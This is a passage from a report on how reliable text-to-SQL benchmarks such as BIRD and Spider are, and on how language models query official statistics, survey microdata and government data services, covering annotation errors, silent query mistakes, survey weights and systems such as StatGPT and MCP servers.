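| The query or hint gets the subject matter wrong | A hint equates "grades 1 through 12" with K-12, which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
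| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Some of these errors are drastic. One Spider question asks for the weather around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf, but the reference query swaps the coordinates and searches for weather in north-western Ukraine.

Ambiguity is the most debatable type of error, because a question with two sensible readings may still have a sensible reference query. Excluding every ambiguously worded item still leaves at least 185 of the 498 Mini-Dev items, or 37 percent, with errors. The real error rate may be higher than 52.8 percent, because nobody systematically reviewed the items that the agent passed as correct.

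An earlier version of the paper, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, reported an error rate of 66.1 percent for Spider 2.0-Snow, or 80 of the same 121 questions. That audit used the questions as worded before the Spider team revised them in July 2025 to remove ambiguities, which probably explains some of the difference. The team updated its reference queries again in October 2025, after the later audit, so the 62.8 percent figure describes an outdated version of the benchmark.

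### What correction did to the scores

Jin and colleagues then picked 100 Dev questions at random, found errors in 48 and corrected them. They ran all 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard whose results they could reproduce on both the original and corrected versions.

Correcting the flawed items changed the 16 systems' scores by −7 to +31 percent of their original values. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first, with 81 correct answers instead of 62, and MAC-SQL rose from fourteenth to fifth. The two former leaders, Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, fell to seventh and eleventh. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the flawed items had lowered the average score by about 8 points out of 100.

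Some of that gain came from clearer questions, which are easier to answer, rather than from fairer marking. The team rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the hints. Of the 26 answers CHESS gained, 12 were on items where only the reference query had changed. In 11 of those, the query CHESS had written for the original item already agreed with the corrected reference.

Jin and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original items correlated strongly with the ranking on the full Dev set (0.85) but only weakly with the ranking on the corrected items (0.32). The audit shows that the old ranking was unreliable, but 100 questions are too few to establish a new one. When systems have similar scores, a few questions can move one of them several places. GSR, for example,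 fell nine places even though its score rose slightly.

### How a faulty reference query misleads

A wrong reference query can make a correct answer fail, as happened to CHESS. It can also let a wrong answer pass if the model makes the same mistake as the annotator. Several BIRD references count rows where they should count distinct people or things. In a table with one row per hospital visit, such a query counts visits when the question is about patients. After the corrections, six OpenSearch-SQL answers that had passed were marked wrong on items where only the reference query had changed. Four of them left out `DISTINCT`, as the annotator had. A system that has learned the annotators' habits can therefore rank above one that writes better queries.

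OpenSearch-SQL had earlier passed 71 of the 100 original items. Only 52 of the 100 were free of errors, so at least 19 of its passes were on flawed items. Many of those errors may not have affected the result, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how many.

A wrong query can pass, even when the reference query is correct, if the test data are too simple. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and a query that sorts them as text puts "11:00.365" before "2:05.000" because it compares the first characters. Every lap in the original data was short enough that this query still returned the right driver. Jin and colleagues added an eleven-minute lap to expose the mistake. They had to change the data in this way for six of the 100 items.

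### Errors that remain and answers that go out of date

BIRD's maintainers published a corrected Dev set in November 2025, after a review by five PhD students and engineers from industry. To check how much it had helped, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 200 random Dev items by hand and found errors in 68 (34 percent). Of those 68, 47 were unchanged in the November release, so at least 23.5 percent of the sample was still faulty.

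Zhou and colleagues also built a program to find errors across the whole set. It runs each question through GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares their queries and results with the reference, and learns how reliable each model is on each kind of query. When all four models agree with each other but not with the reference, that strongly suggests the reference is wrong. The researchers used the program to estimate error rates of about 37 percent in BIRD Dev before its November update and 27 percent in the development set of the original Spider benchmark.

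Published estimates of the error rate in BIRD's development questions range from 7 to 53 percent, mostly because auditors use different methods and definitions of an error. Annotators also disagree about individual items. The two PhD students who labelled items for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86 percent of them, and professors settled the rest.

Spider 2.0-Snow also has a problem familiar from official statistics. Many of its databases receive live updates, but the expected answers are fixed. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examines 32 mismatches between the company's own system and the benchmark and attributes only four to that system. In 20 cases the data had changed since the expected answer was stored. For example, a house price figure had moved from 6.55 to 6.8, and several updates had changed the amounts of flood insurance claims for 2012. Another five cases came from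 differences between Snowflake and the database for which the queries were first written, and in three the data were no longer available. Emergence AI develops text-to-SQL systems and has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but it lists all 32 cases with their causes.

In those 20 cases the scoring program counted an old vintage as correct, so a system that returned the current figure failed. This is the reverse of ChatGPT's error on UK growth, where it gave a figure that the ONS had since revised. A benchmark for official statistics would need to specify the vintage in the question or freeze the data.

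### How a query can run and still be wrong

When a query misspells a column name, the database returns an error and the system can try again. A valid query that answers the wrong question runs without an error, and such queries now make up most failures. In Chen and colleagues' test, 96.24 percent of GPT-5.5's queries ran on Snowflake, but only 61.95 percent gave the expected result. About nine in ten failures therefore produced an answer with no error message, although faulty reference queries probably account for some of them.

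A common cause is a join, the operation that combines rows from two tables. Suppose that someone asks how many pupils attend schools that have received a grant. School A has 500 pupils and two grants, and school B has 300 pupils and one grant. A model might write:

```sql
SELECT SUM(schools.pupils)
FROM schools
JOIN grants ON grants.school_id = schools.school_id;
```

The join makes one row for every grant, and each row carries the school's full number of pupils:

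| School | Pupils | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | A's first grant |
| A | 500 | A's second grant |
| B | 300 | B's only grant |

The query adds 500, 500 and 300 and returns 1,300. The right answer is 800. In general, if school *i* has *pᵢ* pupils and *gᵢ* grants, the query returns Σ *pᵢgᵢ* instead of the sum of *pᵢ* over the schools with at least one grant. Schools with many grants distort the total most, and the result still looks like a plausible number of pupils. A safer query uses the grants table only to decide which schools to include:

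```sql
SELECT SUM(pupils)
FROM schools
WHERE school_id IN (SELECT school_id FROM grants);
```

Using `SUM(DISTINCT pupils)` in the original query returns 800 here, but it adds each different number only once, so two schools with 300 pupils each would contribute 300 to the total instead of 600. All three queries would pass on a test database where every school had exactly one grant and no two schools had the same number of pupils. Human experts also sometimes fail to remove the multiplied rows, and Jin and colleagues found this mistake in four Spider reference queries.

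Missing values cause a different kind of error. If three schools have absence rates of 4 percent, 6 percent and blank, SQL's average function skips the blank and returns 5. A query that first turns the blank into zero returns 3.3. The filter `status <> 'closed'` also drops every school whose status is blank, because SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as neither true nor false. For the same reason, asking for schools whose code is `NOT IN` a list returns nothing if the list contains a blank.

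When asked for the highest or lowest value, a model often sorts the rows and keeps one with `LIMIT 1`. If two counties share the lowest unemployment rate, the answer omits one of them. Ties are common in official statistics because many rates have only one decimal place. Chen and colleagues use the omission of ties as their main example of a semantic error, but since July 2023 BIRD's scoring has accepted queries both with and without the tied rows.

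A query with a wrong filter covers the wrong population or period. Four of Spider's reference queries convert an end date into a time, which gives midnight at the start of that day, so a total for July would leave out nearly all of 31 July. In BIRD's data on Californian schools, a column called `rtype` separates schools from districts, but the annotators labelled it "unuseful". A query that ignores it can rank a whole district alongside individual schools. These queries run without an error message, as would a query on survey data that left out the sampling weights.

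A query that uses the wrong table can return a correct figure for a different question. BIRD's data from an online forum include one table of posts and another of edits to posts, and several reference queries meant to find what a user had posted returned what the user had edited. Sometimes neither table is clearly wrong. For a question about how many posts users created on 21 July 2010, Zhou and colleagues found that two tables record the dates of the same posts but give different counts.

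### ESQ-Bench and silent divergence

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, tried to measure how many passing queries are wrong in this way. They wrote 550 questions for made-up company databases in three tiers of difficulty, with about 10, 50 and 170 tables each, and ran them on Oracle, a database system that many large companies use. Each question was also meant to have a distractor, a plausible wrong query that runs without error. A passing query is silently divergent if its result equals the distractor's result, or if it breaks a stated rule (such as how to treat missing values) on a second database built to test that rule. The rate is:

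silent divergence = passing queries that diverge / all passing queries

Using a second database is a good idea, since it does for every question what Jin and colleagues did with the eleven-minute lap. The comparison with the distractor doesn't work as well. A passing query returns the same result as the reference, so if it also matches the distractor, the reference and the distractor must return the same result. The test data then can't distinguish correct queries from wrong ones, and even a perfect query would count as divergent.

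Mishra and colleagues had not yet finished writing the distractors and second databases for the two harder tiers, so they reported a simpler "operational" rate that a program can calculate. It flags a passing query if its text differs from the reference or if it misses some of the expected rows. A passing query can't miss any rows, so the rate reduces to:

operational rate = (passing queries − queries worded exactly like the reference) / passing queries

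The results are from June 2026, and the models had hints about the schema. In the middle columns, a query that failed to run counts as wrong.

| Tier | GPT-4o, correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct | GPT-4o, passing queries | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 87.4% | 75 | 69 (92.0%) |
| 2 | 51.3% | 65.4% | 117 | 107 (91.5%) |
| 3 | 50.7% | 55.1% | 115 | 114 (99.1%) |

The last column measures only how often GPT-4o reached the expected result with a differently worded query, which is normal and usually harmless. It does not show that more than nine in ten correct-looking answers are wrong. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that differences in wording mostly explain the high rate for the easiest tier. When they applied the formal test to four questions designed to expose trouble with missing values, they confirmed no divergence.

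The design of those questions may be part of the reason. One pair compares `SUM(total_amount)` with a version that first replaces missing amounts with zero. SQL ignores missing values in a sum, so the two results differ only if every amount is missing. An average would have been a better test, as the absence rates show.

ESQ-Bench is more informative about ordinary failures. GPT-4o failed 243 of the 550 questions, and in 170 of those cases its query ran but returned wrong results. Accuracy fell as the databases grew, both for GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results also depend heavily on which queries are counted. On the hardest questions, schema hints lowered GPT-4o's accuracy among queries that ran from 77.8 to 57.2 percent. But only about half of its queries ran without hints, and over all questions in that tier, hints raised its accuracy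 from 40.1 to 50.7 percent.

### What a score predicts for a public data service

A large gap in execution accuracy probably means a real difference in skill. ChatGPT scored 39.30 percent on BIRD's test set in March 2023, and no plausible amount of annotation error explains the rise to 80. But Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with the errors in BIRD Dev, a difference of up to 5.09 points between two systems can't be reliably distinguished from noise. If the hidden test set has similar errors, which they suspect, Gemini-SQL2's lead of about 7 points over GPT-5.5 is probably real, but its lead of 1.7 points over Spektr-SQL may not be. An agency choosing between the top systems should give more weight to cost, security and its own trials than to small differences in score.

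A model that scores 80 percent may give false answers more or less often than one time in five. The audits found errors that push the score in both directions, and the hidden set may differ from the public one. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a text-to-SQL model, scored 68.03 percent on the hidden test set and 59.39 percent on the public Dev set, a gap that its developers can't explain. The difficulty of the questions matters even more. The same model answered 77 percent of the simple test questions correctly and 44 percent of the challenging ones, so a service that mostly handles simple lookups could do better than its benchmark score.

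A public service is also harder because BIRD gives the model the right database and usually a hint, which members of the public don't provide. In May 2024 an IBM system scored 67.86 percent on BIRD with the hints and 57.13 percent without them. Newer models may depend on hints less, but somebody still has to explain what an agency's codes mean. A good description of the data could do this for a public service, as the hints do in BIRD.

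People also ask vaguer questions than those in benchmarks. Emergence AI counted 10 to 12 points in an average Spider question that a careful analyst could interpret in more than one way, such as which date column to use or whether to include blanks. A benchmark's reference query usually settles all of these in advance, but a public service has to choose an interpretation or ask the user. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) tested models on tasks that require interaction with a user. GPT-5 completed only 8.67 percent of them when the conversation followed a fixed pattern and 17.00 percent when the model could decide what to do next. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but these scores are so far below those on BIRD that the two tests must measure partly different skills.

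Execution accuracy also gives every wrong answer a score of 0, whether a count is off by one pupil or by 500. A refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticize in other tests. The metric doesn't check the sentence that the user reads, so a query that returns 19.4 for Wayne County would pass even if the chatbot then wrongly described the figure as a share of all residents.

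An agency can better forecast a model's accuracy by writing test questions for its own tables and including cases known to cause errors in the test data, such as a school with two grants, a blank value or a tie for first place. At least two people should check each reference query independently. An automatic reviewer is a cheap addition. Jin and colleagues' agent cost an average of $0.44 per BIRD question and found 138 of the 161 errors that the Arcwise experts had reported, plus another 90 that they had missed. A person would still need to confirm the agent's reports, since about one in six of those on BIRD was wrong.

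## Tests on survey and administrative data

In benchmarks such as BIRD, a row usually stands for one thing, such as a school or a hospital visit, so counting rows often gives the right count. In a survey file, each row is a person who represents hundreds or thousands of others. In a published statistical table, most rows are totals that a statistical office has already calculated, using definitions it keeps in separate documents. A model can therefore write a valid query on the right official data, with no join errors, and still misread the data without any sign of a mistake.

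### Weights

Suppose a statistical office surveys the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one. It interviews 500 urban and 500 rural people, although 80 percent of the labour force is urban, because it needs enough rural answers to publish a separate rural rate. In the sample, 10 percent of the urban people and 4 percent of the rural people are unemployed. If the whole labour force is 1 million people, each respondent stands for this many:

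| Area | Respondents | Unemployed respondents | People each respondent represents | Estimated unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 500 | 50 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Rural | 500 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | | 88,000 |

The unweighted unemployment rate is 70 out of 1,000, or 7 percent. The correct estimate is 88,000 out of 1 million, or 8.8 percent. The number of people whom a respondent represents is that respondent's weight, *wᵢ*. If *yᵢ* is 1 for an unemployed respondent and 0 for anyone else, then:

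weighted rate = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

These two queries calculate the unweighted and the weighted rate:

```sql
SELECT AVG(100.0 * unemployed) FROM survey;
SELECT SUM(100.0 * weight * unemployed) / SUM(weight) FROM survey;
```

Both calculations run without an error message, but the first ignores the survey weights. The size of its error depends on how much the urban-rural mix differs between the sample and the population, and on how much unemployment differs between urban and rural areas. The error here is (0.5 − 0.8) × (10 − 4) = −1.8 percentage points. If urban and rural unemployment were the same, the error would be zero, so a test on such data would not catch a model that ignores weights.

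Ignoring the sample design also gives a misleading margin of error. A program that treats the 1,000 people as a simple random sample would report 7.0 percent, plus or minus 1.3 points at 90 percent confidence. That range excludes the correct estimate, which has a margin of about 1.8 points.

Real survey weights also correct for people who did not respond. UT Austin's *Reviewing AI Outputs* describes a weak reply to a user planning to analyse a US health survey, in which the AI recommends an ordinary regression without mentioning the survey's design.

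### Other ways to misread a statistic

Every rate covers a particular population, which statisticians call its universe. If 60 percent of adults are in the labour force and the unemployment rate is 8.8 percent, dividing the number of unemployed people by all adults gives 5.3 percent instead, and a reader can't tell from that figure alone that the denominator is wrong.

Comparisons go wrong when a model ignores margins of error. Suppose two counties have poverty rates of 11.0 and 12.0 percent, each with a margin of 1.0 point. For independent samples, the margin on the difference is:

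√(1.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.4 points

The gap of 1.0 points is smaller than that, so the data do not show that the second county is poorer. Overlapping ranges are not a reliable test, because two ranges can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If the second county's rate were 12.5, the ranges would overlap from 11.5 to 12.0, but the gap of 1.5 points would be significant.

Definitions can also differ between tables or change over time. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the Netherlands. Statistics Netherlands changed how it calculates electricity prices for its consumer price index in 2023. One of its tables may count biomass as green energy while another leaves it out. If a municipality merges with a larger neighbour, a chart of the larger municipality's population will show a jump even if nobody has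 moved.

Offices also suppress cells, withholding small counts that could identify individuals. If three towns have 40, 25 and a suppressed number of cases, a SQL sum returns 65 as the regional total, even if the published total is 71. A chatbot that subtracted 65 from 71 would reveal the 6 cases that the office meant to protect. Offices often withhold a second cell to prevent this.

Survey files may store a missing answer as a number. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examines AI agents that reanalysed an international survey, in which the code 999,996 in the 1996 household income column meant "no answer". If 990 people had an average income of 40,000 and ten others had that code, a plain average would be about 49,600. The paper that the agents were trying to reproduce and its supplement both left four choices unexplained, including how to treat this code and how to group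 education levels that the survey had coded differently in 1996 and 2006. Runs made different defensible choices, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

Human analysts make many of the same mistakes. *Analytic Errors in Analysis of Public Health Survey Data Are Avoidable* (Ward, 2018) cites a review that found 616 likely analytic errors in 100 journal articles that reused data from national surveys. Models have probably learned from articles like these.

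### Mathematica's test on census microdata

Mathematica, a US policy research firm, tested whether models could produce estimates from microdata, records on individual respondents with identifying details removed. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes 35 tasks using public microdata from the American Community Survey, a large, continuous Census Bureau survey of US households. The team validated an answer to each task in advance. Some tasks required a description of the population, such as a weighted rate, and others required an estimate of the causal effect of one thing on another.

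The team tested each model under two conditions. In the reasoning-only condition, the model had no data and could not run code, so it could answer correctly only from memory or by luck. The team used this condition mainly to check for data leakage, which would invalidate the test. The models' errors in this condition were often large enough to change a decision. In the other condition, the model wrote Python code, ran it on the data and could revise it.

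Letting the models run code made a large difference. A companion article by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), also called *Trusting your LLM*, reports that models that could run code got between 75 and 92 percent of the descriptive tasks right. ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right but missed some population estimates. Other models varied more on the causal tasks than on the descriptive ones, so population estimates were not harder for every model.

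The survey example suggests why a strong model might find causal tasks easier. If a training scheme cuts unemployment by 2 points in both town and country, a model that omits the survey weights still finds an effect of 2 points, because the error is the same with and without the scheme and cancels out. Its estimate of the unemployment rate is still 1.8 points too low. The errors no longer cancel if the scheme works better in one area than in the other. Causal tasks also tend to follow standard procedures that specify the outcome, the groups and the method, while a request for a population estimate can leave the model to choose which people to include, which weight to use and how to treat missing codes.

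The samples are small. If Mathematica ran each task once, scores of 75 and 92 percent would both be possible only with 12 or 24 descriptive tasks, and the best and worst models would differ by two or four tasks. Mathematica also advises agencies on evaluating AI, so it has an interest in showing that such evaluations are needed.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found the opposite pattern of difficulty. Agents had to reproduce published social-science findings without the original code, and they reproduced descriptive statistics more easily than the main results. Both findings can be true, because descriptive tables in research papers often just summarise the people in the study, whereas Mathematica's descriptive tasks asked about the US population, which required weights. More than 80 percent of the values produced by GPT-5.4, the best agent in the reproduction test, fell within the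 original 95 percent confidence intervals. Many of the largest discrepancies came from mismatched units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data.

Nigenda and colleagues also found that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered every model's performance. This is consistent with the case of the agents that had to guess how to handle the code 999,996.

### Querying published tables

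Most members of the public want a figure that a statistical office has already published, with the survey weights applied. The model then has to find the right row. An early test of this was StatBot.Swiss, part of a project to build a chatbot for Swiss public data. A federal data science centre ran the project with the regional statistical offices (Lavrynets, *StatBot.Swiss*, 2023). Nooralahzadeh, Zhang and colleagues published the test set, which has 455 questions in English and German, with reference queries, on 35 databases (*StatBot.Swiss*, 2024).

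One study tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, both long since replaced. GPT-3.5 reached an execution accuracy of 13.52 percent when the prompt included only a description of the database, and 41.68 percent when it also included five similar questions with their queries. Mixtral rose from 5.82 to 28.39 percent with six examples. The gain from examples suggests that the models knew less about how the tables worked than about SQL.

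Some errors came from confusion about granularity, the level of detail in each row. The Swiss table of police-recorded offences has rows for individual offences and a row for their total, so a query that adds up every row counts each offence at least twice. Confusion of this kind caused most of the wrong queries on two tables of government spending.

The scoring was also too strict for some answers. For a question about which canton earned the most from tourism in 2016, the reference query returned only the canton's name, so a query that also returned the amount failed. Under a lenient rule that accepted extra or missing parts, GPT-3.5's best score rose to about 50 percent. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues think the true rate lies between the strict and lenient scores.

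Nobody seems to have rerun the Swiss questions on current models. The closest test is LOCuST, a Dutch benchmark by Lageweg and colleagues from November 2026. It has 2,559 questions in English and Dutch about 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands. BIRD gives a model the right database, but LOCuST also tests whether a system can find the right table among more than a thousand. The tables consist largely of codes, whose meanings are stored separately as metadata.

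One question asks for average pupil numbers at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The reference query contains these conditions:

```sql
WHERE Periods IN ('2004SJ00', '2003SJ00')
AND EducationType = 'A025280'
AND IdeologicalBasis = 'A041917'
AND Schoolsize = 'A041906'
```

The code `A041906` means schools with fewer than 101 pupils. A query that used `A041907`, which differs by one digit and means schools with 101 to 201 pupils, would return an equally believable figure. The reference answer, 13,755, is the total number of pupils in schools with fewer than 101 pupils, averaged over the two years, but a reader could easily think the question asks for the average size of a school.

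Lageweg and colleagues tested four models on the English questions, first with the right tables supplied and then with a search program choosing five tables for the prompt. They scored execution accuracy and a new measure, observation F1, which compares the columns and codes in the model's query with those in the reference:

observation F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in the model's query + items in the reference)

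| Model | Execution accuracy, right tables given | Observation F1, right tables given | Observation F1, tables found by search | Queries that missed an expected filter, right tables given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 10% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 17.7% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 12% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 9% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3% | 0.73 | 0.47 | 22.8% |

Execution accuracy makes the models look much worse than they are, because the reference results include a column for every filter and the models often leave these columns out. When asked how much electricity the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen received in 2010, GPT 6 returned only the right number and scored zero. Depending on the model and language, 17 to 53 percent of questions got answers that had exactly the right data and values but failed even a lenient version of the test.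 More than half of the answers in the best run were therefore right.

Observation F1, by contrast, can be too lenient. If the reference query has one measure and three codes, a model that gets everything right except the year scores 0.75, even though its answer is wrong. The share of questions for which the query selected exactly the right data is a better guide. With the right tables supplied, it ranged from 31 percent for Llama to 70 percent for GPT 6 across both languages.

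Most of the remaining mistakes are in queries that run without an error. Only 1 percent of GPT 6's English queries failed to run. When a query missed an expected filter, the model had usually chosen a wrong code rather than left the filter out. On 45 of the 307 English questions that all four models answered, every model chose wrong codes or categories. Either the metadata misled them all or some of the reference queries are wrong, which would be unsurprising given the audits of BIRD. Four experts from Statistics Netherlands checked every question, but GPT-4.1 had drafted the wording from automatically generated queries, and in English it tended to spell out every detail, whereas real users would be vaguer.

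Many of the other failures occurred because the system didn't find the right tables. The better of two search programs put every needed table in its top five results for 65 percent of the English questions and 56 percent of the Dutch ones. Some tables differ only in the year they cover, because Statistics Netherlands publishes separate regional tables when municipal boundaries change. A system that picks the wrong one may return a correct figure for a municipality with different borders.

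### Charts from Dutch statistics

These choices are even harder for the user to see in a chart. In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Rogiers and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 25 requests for charts, using seven popular tables from Statistics Netherlands. People scored each chart and its code on 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the filters matched the user's intent.

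A search program ranked tables for each request and gave the models the first one. The right table came first for 36 percent of the requests and appeared in the top ten for 80 percent. Suleymanli and colleagues argue that most of the other tables the models received contained the requested data or something similar. Similar data may not include the official figure a user wants.

Every model was weakest at handling the data, scoring 4.9 to 7.4 out of 10, compared with 7.8 to 9.0 for code. One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands, three islands with Dutch municipal status. Only OpenAI's o1 grouped the births by region. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 grouped them by year, and Claude 3.5 produced one average for all the islands. A reader could not have told from these three charts that the models had not plotted what was requested.

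Claude 3.7 scored 9.4 for data when it could run its code, look at the chart and revise it for up to 25 steps. The test did not include Claude 3.7 without that loop, so some of the gain over the older models may come from the newer model rather than the loop. The search often missed the right table, so the score can't mean that 94 percent of the charts showed what the user wanted.

The paper's first example, which Claude 3.7 made with the loop, shows another problem that the checklist might miss. It compares domestic and foreign turnover in Dutch industry by averaging the turnover index across all sectors. If that is a simple average, a tiny industry counts as much as a large one, which is the same mistake as in the 7 percent unemployment rate. No model used the system's tool for asking a person for help with an ambiguous request.

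### Expert notes for census questions

If models fail because they lack information about what a figure can support, an agency could supply it. In *Pragmatics*, Webb (2026) tested two ways of supplying it. The work is part of an open-source project that is independent of the Census Bureau, according to the project's page on the directory Glama, *Open Census MCP Server*. An earlier draft, *Pragmatics as Point-of-Decision Expert Judgment for Federal Statistical Data* (2026), describes the full set-up.

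Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 39 questions under three conditions, always with tools that fetched live census data. In the first, it had no guidance. In the second, a search program added the five most similar passages from 354 pages of Census Bureau handbooks. In the third, the model had to consult 36 short, expert-curated notes, nearly all drawn from the same pages.

According to one note, an estimate is too uncertain to rely on if its coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the estimate, exceeds 40 percent. For a poverty rate of 10 percent with a margin of error of 8 points, the standard error is 8 / 1.645, or about 4.9, and the coefficient is 49 percent. Other notes warn against comparing one-year with five-year estimates and explain that consecutive five-year estimates share four years of data. Fifteen of the questions were routine, such as one about the unemployment rate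 in Wayne County, Michigan. The rest contained difficulties, such as a request for monthly employment figures from a survey that doesn't publish any.

Versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini then compared the answers in pairs and scored them for quality. No human expert scored them.

| Result | No guidance | Retrieved passages | Expert notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 0.990 | 1.144 | 1.528 |
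| Factual claims in the answers | 253 | 355 | 353 |
| Claims that an automatic check matched to the census data | 78.3% | 74.6% | 91.2% |
| The same, among fully checkable claims | 100.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Cost per question | $0.028 | $0.082 | $0.113 |

Answers produced with the notes were better than those produced with no guidance by 1.44 standard deviations of the paired differences, and better than those produced with the retrieved passages by 0.92. The largest gain was in how well the answers communicated uncertainty.

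The fourth row shows that the model copied figures from the data service almost perfectly in all three conditions. The rise from 78.3 to 91.2 percent therefore came from more exact references to tables, places and years, which made the answers easier to check, rather than from fewer wrong numbers.

The scoring may exaggerate the benefit of the notes. The judges' rubric gives full marks for uncertainty to an answer that states and interprets the margin of error, and the notes include instructions for doing this. Webb expected the notes to help most with difficult questions, but they helped more with routine ones. Webb concludes that even simple questions benefit from expert context. Another possible explanation is that the judges rewarded caveats that a person asking for the population of California would not need.

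The comparison with retrieved passages is also not quite fair. The prompt required the model to read the notes first, but only invited it to use the passages "where applicable". A small, general-purpose search model chose the passages, and a better search might have closed some of the gap. Given these results, short expert notes are still worth trying, at about 9 cents a question. A test with human judges, a second author for the notes and newer models would show how much of the gain is real.

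### Footnotes, and questions without an answer

In a project for the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, used an evaluation tool to compare Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 with and without information about the dataset. *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data* reports that AI systems often miss information in metadata, footnotes, release notes and revision notes unless the prompt asks for it. People who need this information may not know to ask for it. NORC presents the finding as a lesson from the project and gives no error rate.

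NORC also advises evaluators to accept any valid route to an answer. The Swiss and Dutch scores show the effect of enforcing a single route. BIRD and Spider 2.0 are still better tests of whether a model can write a complicated query, but the tests on official data better measure whether it can choose the right universe, code, table and weight. Mistakes in those choices cause most of the errors that a user of a statistical service would never notice. However, most of the official-data tests are small, and their scoring is no more settled than that of the SQL benchmarks.

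These tests also barely measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. Webb's rubric gives full marks to a reply that explains why no suitable estimate exists, but only a few questions in the set call for such a reply. LOCuST's test sets have none. Lageweg and colleagues want to add them, and suggest "Which cities in The Netherlands have more inhabitants than Amsterdam?" Since Amsterdam is the largest city in the country, a correct query would return an empty table, and the model would have to explain why.

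## Experiments that connect models to official data services

Several public bodies have tried systems in which the numbers come from an official service instead of the language model. The model turns the user's question into a request, the service looks up the figure, and the model passes it on. Webb's census test used this arrangement, and Claude copied the figures almost without error. Tebrake and colleagues at the IMF promise that users of their system, StatGPT, will get the exact published figure "every time". But that figure may not answer the user's question if the model writes the wrong request.

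### One question through StatGPT

The IMF built StatGPT with EPAM, a software company. Suppose that somebody asks how fast Canada's economy grew in 2024. According to *CLAUDE.md*, a file that guides an AI coding assistant through StatGPT's code, the system then goes through six steps:

1. It puts the question into a standard form.
2. It picks out the country and the period, here Canada and 2024.
3. It looks for the indicator, using keywords, a search by meaning and the model's own reasoning. "Grew" could refer to real GDP, GDP at current prices or GDP per person, and the system has to settle on one.
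4. It chooses a dataset that contains the indicator, such as the *World Economic Outlook*.
5. It checks that the dataset has a value for Canada in 2024.
6. It sends the query and formats the figure that comes back.

The IMF's code for real GDP growth is `NGDP_RPCH`, according to OpenSkillIndex's *imf-data-api-guide*, so the SDMX string would look something like `CAN.NGDP_RPCH.A`, where the three parts stand for Canada, real GDP growth and annual data. The model fills in the parts of a request instead of writing a program, so it can't duplicate rows with a bad join or average two measures together.

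A table in Tebrake's 2025 talk gives Canada's growth in 2024 as 1.3 percent. The figure seems to come from the October 2024 *Outlook*, published before the year ended, so a faithful answer would have to present it as a forecast.

StatGPT's code also includes tools that search publications, a glossary and the web. A number from a web page would not have the same assurance as one from the API. EPAM's *Market Research Society Report* describes every interaction with the system as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A database does return the same figure for the same query, but a language model writes the query, and Crane and colleagues found that Claude's answers varied about as much as usual even at the least random setting.

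### One question through an MCP server

With an MCP server, the user's own chatbot looks for the right data, guided only by the descriptions of the server's tools. In an example from Mendoza and colleagues, a user asks what percentage of adults went to the dentist in Worcester County, Massachusetts, in 2018. The last column of this table gives examples of what could go wrong at each step.

| Step | Who does it | Possible error |
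|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool `get_cdc_places_data` | Model | It ignores the tool and searches the web |
| Fill in 2018, the measure code `DENTIST` and "county" | Model | It enters the wrong year or measure |
| Turn these into an API request | Server | It asks for a release that lacks 2018 data |
| Return the record | CDC's API | It is out of service |
| Write the reply | Model | It uses the Worcester County in Maryland, or leaves out the margin of error |

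Mendoza demonstrated the difference at an online event in January 2026 with a question about short sleep in the same county and year. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* reports that without the server, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web, failed to reach the dataset and explained how to look up the figure. With the server, it immediately gave the figure, a confidence interval and the county's population.

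### What the chatbots managed alone

The demonstration drew on the US Digital Corps pilot, which ran in July and August 2025. The Corps announced the full report in May 2026. The team tested models on PLACES and on USAspending, which records federal contracts, grants and loans.

On 24 July 2025, the team asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending. Some questions called for a number, some were about method, and the rest required a comparison or a calculation. The team asked each model every question ten times, each time in a new chat, and graded the replies as correct, partly correct, incorrect or no answer.

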